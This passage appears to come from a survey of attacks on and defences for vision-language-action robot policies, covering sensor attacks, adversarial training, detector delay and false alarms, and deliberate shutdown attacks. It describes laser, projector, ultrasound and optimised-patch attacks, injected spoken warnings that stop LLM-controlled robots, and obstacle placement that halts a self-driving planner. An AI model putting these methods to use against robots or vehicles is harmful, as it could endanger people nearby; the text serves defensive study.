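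Lu, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the designers of UPA-RFAS, trained VLAs on attacks that target the sensor directly. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, simulate six attacks on cameras and two on microphones:

- A laser can blind the camera, or add coloured stripes because the sensor reads the image line by line.
- A projector can throw false images into the scene or onto the lens.
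- Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the data on its way from the camera, which produces purple stripes or joins parts of different frames.
- Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor of a stabilised camera, so that the software corrects for movement that isn't there and blurs the picture.
- Sound or light that people don't notice can drown out a spoken instruction or add a false one.

For several of these attacks, the researchers recorded the effect on real equipment and added it to simulated inputs at three strengths. They based the other attacks on patterns from earlier studies. They first trained a VLA on clean data, then mixed in some attacked data. They report that the trained models withstand the attacks better and perform as well as before on clean data.

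This approach has an advantage over masking, which can't cover a beam that alters the whole image. But the training examples are fixed patterns, not the result of a search against the model. The threat model also includes only attackers who know nothing about the VLA, so it excludes those who use the trained model's gradients to design the projected image.

### A method between the two

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines random disturbances with a search for harmful ones. It covers 17 kinds of disturbance, including dead pixels, a shifted camera, irrelevant objects, confusing instructions and errors in the robot's movement. Training uses the search in three places.

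It chooses which kind of input disturbance to train on next. Each kind $i$ has a score $r_i$ for how much it raises the loss, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps so far, $n_i$ is how often the program has chosen kind $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly it favours kinds it has rarely tried. Suppose that after 1,000 steps with $\alpha = 1$, dead pixels have a score of 0.5 from 400 tries, and shifted images have 0.2 from 20 tries. The totals are 0.63 and 0.79, so the program picks shifted images, in case the low score was bad luck.

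Training then uses the gradient to add a faint change to the image, at most 8/255 per pixel. It also alters the demonstrated movement by up to 0.03, in the direction the model fits worst, so that the policy copes better when its movements are slightly off. Guo and colleagues found errors in the movement particularly dangerous. Random errors of 0.05 cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and errors of 0.1 made the model fail completely.

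They also trained π0 on randomly chosen input disturbances, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. The table gives success rates in LIBERO.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Noise in the image | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| Constant error in the movement | 23.0% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
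| Average of all 17 kinds | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Training on random disturbances made the policy better at some things and worse at others, and the average fell slightly. RobustVLA raised the average by 14 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from following gradients, because the two training methods differ in several ways. For instance, RobustVLA uses a program to choose the disturbance, and without it the average was 69.3%.

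On a real Fairino arm with 25 demonstrations of one task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed attempts and π0 in 37.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the gap narrowed, with success rates of 95.0% and 65.0%, so part of RobustVLA's benefit may come from learning more from a small set of demonstrations.

Guo and colleagues used worst-case search to train the model but tested it on 17 ordinary disturbances. None of these was an optimised patch, and none adapted to the trained policy. The method may help against patches, but these results don't show that it does.

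The choice of training examples strongly affects the results. Xie and colleagues compared RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA on OpenVLA with the same disturbances. When they added strong random noise to the image, RobustVLA succeeded in 60.9% of rollouts, STRONG-VLA in 1.0% and the original model in 0.8%. When they changed the colours, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 69.3% and RobustVLA in 38.1%. Xie and colleagues attribute the first result to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. Since a robot's resistance to plain noise depends this much on its training examples, it may not carry over to patterns that an attacker designs.

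### What the robot loses on ordinary tasks

Adversarial training can reduce a policy's accuracy on clean images. Suppose a policy estimates the position of a cup from one strong cue with a weight of 1 and 100 faint cues, such as slight differences in shading, with a weight of 0.1 each. An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.1 can move the estimate by 0.1 through the strong cue and by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 through the faint ones. Training against this attacker pushes the weights of the faint cues towards zero, which makes the policy harder to mislead but discards the information they carry on clean images.

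For robots, this once looked like a reason not to use adversarial training. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) that it causes three kinds of error in neural controllers: some come and go, some persist, and some appear only under certain conditions. These errors are more serious than a slight drop in a classifier's accuracy because they may make a robot drive into something even when nobody is attacking it.

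In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested newer training methods on three tasks: self-driving in a realistic simulator, navigation with a mobile robot, and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the trade-off a little, but the harm to ordinary performance was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

The recent VLA studies report far smaller losses. The table shows success rates without an attack, before and after training.

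| Method | What it trains | Training examples | Clean success in LIBERO | New attacks on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Visual encoder | EDPA patches | OpenVLA: 74.7% → 73.2% | None described |
| SARF | Visual encoder | AGSD patches | OpenVLA: 76.8% → 76.5% | Yes, in simulation |
| APFT | Visual encoder | VASA patches | OpenVLA: 76.8% → 76.7% | Yes, in simulation |
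| RobustVLA | Policy | Ordinary disturbances, chosen for harm, and small worst-case changes | π0: 96.0% → 95.5% | No |
| STRONG-VLA | Policy | Ordinary disturbances of rising difficulty | OpenVLA: 70.25% → 69.25%; π0: 89.75% → 92.50% | No |

Several differences could explain this. The older studies dealt with small changes to the whole input, whereas a patch leaves most of the cues in an image intact, so the policy can still use them. The VLA methods also start from a trained model, and either keep its behaviour close to the original or train it on clean data again afterwards. But the new studies measure the loss mainly in LIBERO, so they could miss the loss of an ability that LIBERO hardly tests.

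In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked SmolVLA, a small VLA, with a spotlight. They used a search program to choose the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width, and the model's success rate fell to 0% on all three LIBERO suites they tested. They then trained the model on images with random changes of hue, brightness, contrast and other properties. After this training, it succeeded under the optimised spotlight in 78.8% of rollouts on the Spatial suite and 93.2% on the Object suite. Without the spotlight, its success rate stayed within two percentage points of its earlier level on those two suites but fell from 58.4% to 50.2% on the Long suite.

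The model had learned to ignore colour. It still reached success rates of up to 90.5% with grey images. On a real arm that had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape, it succeeded in at most 48.8% of attempts, compared with 78.8% for the model without this training. A robot that chose at random but handled every ball perfectly would succeed in 50%.

Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by keeping the hue constant during training and varying only the other properties. The success rate on the two-colour task rose to 95.0% without an attack and 88.8% under the spotlight. They state a min-max objective, but use random sampling instead of searching for the worst case, which would take too much computation. The method is therefore another case of training on ordinary disturbances.

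An encoder trained against patches could have the same kind of loss. If the training patches are all brightly coloured squares with sharp edges, the encoder may learn to ignore anything similar, including a printed label that the robot has to read or a patterned cup it has to grasp. Yin and Zhang acknowledge that tying the encoder to its old behaviour might make it worse with unfamiliar objects. We can't tell from their real-arm trials whether either problem occurs, because all 500 trials of the APFT policy had a patch in view. They report a success rate without a patch only for the original policy, at 71.6%.

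## Delay, false alarms and safe responses on a running robot

Most defences other than adversarial training run while the robot moves, so they can slow it down. Those that raise alarms will sometimes do so when there is no attack. Tests on single images don't fully measure either problem, and most simulated rollouts leave out the harm that delay can do.

### How long a decision can take

A controller that runs 30 times per second needs a new movement every 33 milliseconds. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, measured 80 milliseconds for one call to the policy π0.5 on an RTX 4090, a fast desktop graphics processor, and 303 milliseconds on the cheaper RTX 4060. Even without a defence, the policy is too slow to predict each movement separately, so each call predicts a chunk of movements and the robot carries out several of them before using the next prediction.

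Let $L$ be the time one decision takes, including any defence, and $E$ the time the robot then spends moving. If the robot waits during each decision, its average reaction time to a sudden change in the scene is

$$\tfrac12(L+E) + L = 1.5L + 0.5E .$$

On average, the change comes halfway through a cycle, and the next decision then takes another $L$. With three movements per decision, π0.5 reacts in an average of 170 milliseconds on the faster processor. If a defence makes 27 calls one after another, as CertVLA does in the best case with 25 masks, the average reaction time rises to 3.3 seconds.

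Carrying out more movements per decision gives the software more time, up to a limit. Suppose the robot keeps moving while the software computes the next chunk of 50 movements, which takes as long as $d$ movements. When the chunk arrives, its first $d$ movements are out of date. The other $50-d$ have to last until the following chunk arrives, another $d$ movements later, so $d$ can be at most 25. Twenty-five movements take 0.83 seconds, enough for ten calls on the faster processor and two on the slower one.

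Longer plans also slow the robot's reactions, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out. A patch that comes into view can't affect a chunk the policy has already computed. But once the policy has processed an image with the patch, the robot may carry out 25 bad movements before it uses another image. A fast detector that checks every camera frame could interrupt the chunk sooner. Tests of VLAs often use far fewer movements per decision, such as five for π0 in *FailureSpot* (2026).

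### When objects don't wait

In an ordinary LIBERO task, the objects stay where they are while the software computes, so a slow defence makes the rollout longer but rarely makes it fail. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the targets move. With a target moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Old images do most harm in tasks that need precision, because the target has moved by the time the robot acts, while pauses do most harm in tasks that need continuous motion.

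RECLAIM takes 549 milliseconds per step on average, and a target moving at about 10 centimetres per second would travel 5.5 centimetres in that time. The success rates reported for RECLAIM and CertVLA in LIBERO do not account for delay, which could lower them substantially on a conveyor belt. Wen and colleagues found that computing the next chunk of actions while the robot moves recovers some of the success lost to delay. But this requires calling the policy more often, which leaves less computing time for a defence.

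An attacker might also try to slow the defence down. CertVLA stops checking as soon as one anchor passes, so a patch that makes anchors fail could raise the number of calls per decision from 27 towards the maximum of 651. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that a robot that acts late can collide with something or drop what it is carrying.

### False alarms over a whole rollout

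A detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of clean frames may sound accurate, but a rollout contains many frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 frames is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95 .$$

To bring this down to 5%, the rate per frame would have to be about 0.017%, or one false alarm in nearly 6,000 frames.

Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. A reflection that sets off the detector in one frame will probably set it off in the next. The table assumes that false alarms come in blocks of equal length, and that 1% of all clean frames still trigger a false alarm.

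| Length of each block | Rollouts with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 95% |
| 10 frames | 26% |
| 30 frames | 10% |
| The whole rollout | 1% |

Correlated errors interrupt fewer rollouts than independent ones, but each false alarm lasts longer. They also make it less effective to wait for several alarms in a row before responding, which is a common remedy. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.03% of rollouts, but this would hardly help against a reflection that lasts a second.

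The rate per frame therefore doesn't determine how often the robot will stop, so an operator has to measure that over whole rollouts. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for ordinary failures that records how the alarm score changes over successful rollouts. It then sets a threshold for each moment so that a new successful rollout stays below all of them with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same approach because scores change during a task and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this.

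This guarantee holds only if new rollouts come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a SAFE-style detector to a 5% false-alarm rate but measured an average of 26.5% on held-out rollouts.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC, the chance that an attacked frame scores higher than a clean one, summarises performance over all thresholds, but a robot has to use a single threshold, usually one that gives very few false alarms.

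Suppose 1% of clean frames score higher than every attacked frame, and the other 99% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one attacked frame also causes false alarms on at least 1% of clean frames, which can mean a false alarm in 95% of rollouts.

The choice of test rollouts can also inflate AUROC. In the study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed rollout ran to the time limit, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. One detector, which measured how long the arm had gone without moving much, had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole rollouts but 0.637 over the early part of each task.

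Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts under attack, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean rollouts with a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} .$$

If one rollout in 1,000 is under attack, $d$ is 98% and $f$ is 5%, then 100,000 rollouts produce 98 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

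It may still be right to act on the alarms. With these numbers there are 51 false alarms for each real one, so responding is worthwhile if responding to a real attack prevents more than 51 times the harm that a needless response causes. Slowing down for a second easily meets that condition if the attack could injure someone, but shutting down a production line probably doesn't if the attack would only make the robot drop a sponge.

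Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary failures, which occurred in 11% to 14% of rollouts. The robot responded by stopping and starting again, and they assumed that a reset was as great a loss as ten typical successful attempts. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted fewer than about 2.0% to 3.3% of successful rollouts. A real detector interrupted about 7%, and using it was worse than never intervening. Their calculation counts time and resets but not damage or injury, so it undervalues intervening against dangerous attacks.

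### What the robot should do after an alarm

False alarms do little harm when the robot's response is mild. The joint check by Wang, Xu and Li raised false alarms on 1.7% of OpenVLA's clean frames, but it hardly affected the success rate without an attack because it only hides a few suspicious tiles from the policy. If the arm had stopped at every alarm, it might have finished few tasks.

Even when a problem is real, stopping isn't always the best response. To compare responses, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of simulated rollouts every few steps, then restarted from each saved point many times. In 14 of 66 failed rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT, there was a point from which the policy would probably have succeeded by carrying on. With a short script that paused the arm, put down anything it was holding and pulled it back before continuing, the number rose to 33.

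The script did not always help. Weakening the policy by adding larger random errors to its movements reduced the number of rescuable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. The last good moment to use the script was typically around step 64 of 220, but the detector for lack of movement raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

These were ordinary failures. After an attack, a new attempt may fail in the same way because the patch is still on the table. The robot then needs a response that removes the patch's influence, or a person has to remove the patch.

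Each of the other responses has its own weakness:

- Slowing down gives the defence more time per centimetre of movement, but doesn't help if the object is moving or a car is blocking fast traffic.
- Ignoring one sensor works only if the robot knows which one is wrong. Otherwise an attacker could make it discard the sensor that is still working.
- Calling a person takes time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a robot that performs 200 tasks a day would call about ten times a day for nothing.

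Calling in a person can also make things worse, as it did for a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking the road (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Too Afraid to Drive*). The car called remote operators twice, other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past, and the trip ended up more than ten minutes late. Wan and colleagues also warn that emergency braking in places such as motorway exits can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. It is also unsafe for a drone to switch off its motors in flight, or for a robot arm to freeze while holding a pan over a flame.

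When their checks fail, RECLAIM and CertVLA still give the robot a movement to carry out instead of stopping it. The robot can therefore keep working through false alarms, but it also keeps moving when the defence has failed.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

If a robot stops at every alarm, an attacker who wants it to stop can use a conspicuous patch and no longer has to balance the patch's harm against the risk of detection. In Wang, Xu and Li's trials on a real arm, a standard patch set off the detector in every defended attempt. If the arm had stopped at each alarm, it would have completed none of those attempts, fewer than with no defence.

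An attacker can also freeze a policy that has no alarm. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) optimised images that made three VLAs stop acting, with an average success rate of 76.2%. If the robot is already cautious, the attacker may not need optimised images. Wan and colleagues looked for harmless-looking roadside objects that would make the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware stop or give up a manoeuvre. Their search program found nine flaws in three planning programs, and seven of the flaws could stop the car permanently.

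One flaw in Apollo comes from a safety margin. The program leaves 0.4 metres beside every stationary obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide. If a cardboard box sits just outside each edge of a 2.8-metre lane, the program counts only 2.0 metres as free and stops the car, although it would fit with 69 centimetres to spare. None of the defences against misleading patches would help, because the sensors have measured everything correctly.

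In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) test an attack that plays a short false warning, such as "thermal runaway detected in motor", through a hidden speaker. The robot's language model treats it as a real alert. In simulated household tasks with four models, such phrases stopped the robot in up to 98.3% of trials. Every instruction to distrust the audio that reduced the attack's success also made the model less responsive to real hazards.

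Two different warnings were two to four times as effective as the same warning given twice, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence. A rule that stops the robot only when two detectors agree could fail in the same way if an attacker can trigger both. Warnings that the models could check against the camera image, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked.

*Not an Accident* (2026) describes an even less conspicuous attack on humanoid robots that take requests from several people. The attacker makes an ordinary request that moves the robot to a position where its own safety filter stops it from finishing someone else's task. The attacker has to know the filter's settings but doesn't need an adversarial patch or access to the robot's software.

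### Combining defences

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If they miss independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But an attacker could optimise a single patch against both detectors, and it might get past them every time.

The false alarm rate also depends on how the robot combines the alarms. Suppose each detector raises a false alarm in 5% of clean rollouts, independently of the other. If the robot responds to either alarm, an attacker has to evade both detectors, but the robot responds unnecessarily in almost 10% of clean rollouts. Requiring both alarms cuts this to 0.25%, but then the attacker has to evade only one detector.

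NutVLM, the driving defence by Peng and colleagues, uses a detector to sort images into clean ones, ones with a patch, and ones with faint changes everywhere. It covers patches with grey. For faint changes, it adds words to the model's instruction, and a short optimisation chooses these words to draw the model's attention back to the scene.

The benefit was small. On questions about traffic signs, the average score rose from 52.5 to 56.3 out of 100 with patches, and from 40.9 to 41.7 under the strongest attack on the whole image. The detector's AUROC on driving images was only 0.799. The system processed 0.44 frames per second, or one frame about every 2.3 seconds, in which time a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 32 metres. Most of this delay was there before Peng and colleagues added the instruction step, which lowered the rate only from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second.

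It is also unclear whether the added words help. Peng and colleagues report an average score under whole-image attacks of 44.99 with the added words and 44.80 with grey masking. But they give two scores for the mildest attack, 46.83 in this comparison and 45.71 elsewhere. With the lower score, the average would be 44.77, slightly worse than masking. They did not test the combined defence on a moving vehicle or against an attack optimised for the whole combination. An attacker could try to make a patch look like a faint change, so that the defence adds words instead of covering the patch.

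Nobody appears to have published a test of two VLA defences together against a patch optimised to beat both. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, where adding random transformations or thermometer encoding to adversarial training produced less robust classifiers than adversarial training alone.

Combined defences are more likely to help if they place conflicting demands on the attacker. RECLAIM and attention-protective fine-tuning both rely on the policy's attention, so a patch that does harm without attracting much of it might defeat both. Combining fine-tuning with the joint check looks more promising, since the patch would have to mislead the fine-tuned policy while leaving its view of the arm intact. Fine-tuning adds no delay, though the operator would have to collect new examples of typical arm and background features for the check. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered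 Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends combining checks on movements with checks on the robot's plans and on where its information came from, because a check on single movements can miss a danger that builds up slowly.

The order of the defence layers can matter as much as which ones are used. CertVLA's proof requires that once a mask covers the patch, the image is the same as it would be without an attack. If RECLAIM edits the image first, the patch can influence which other regions RECLAIM changes, and those changes remain after the patch is covered. The proof would still hold if the masks were applied first and RECLAIM ran separately on each masked copy, with no memory shared between copies or carried over from earlier frames. But each of the 27 or more copies would then need its own trial edits, and one full RECLAIM decision already takes about 5.9 seconds.
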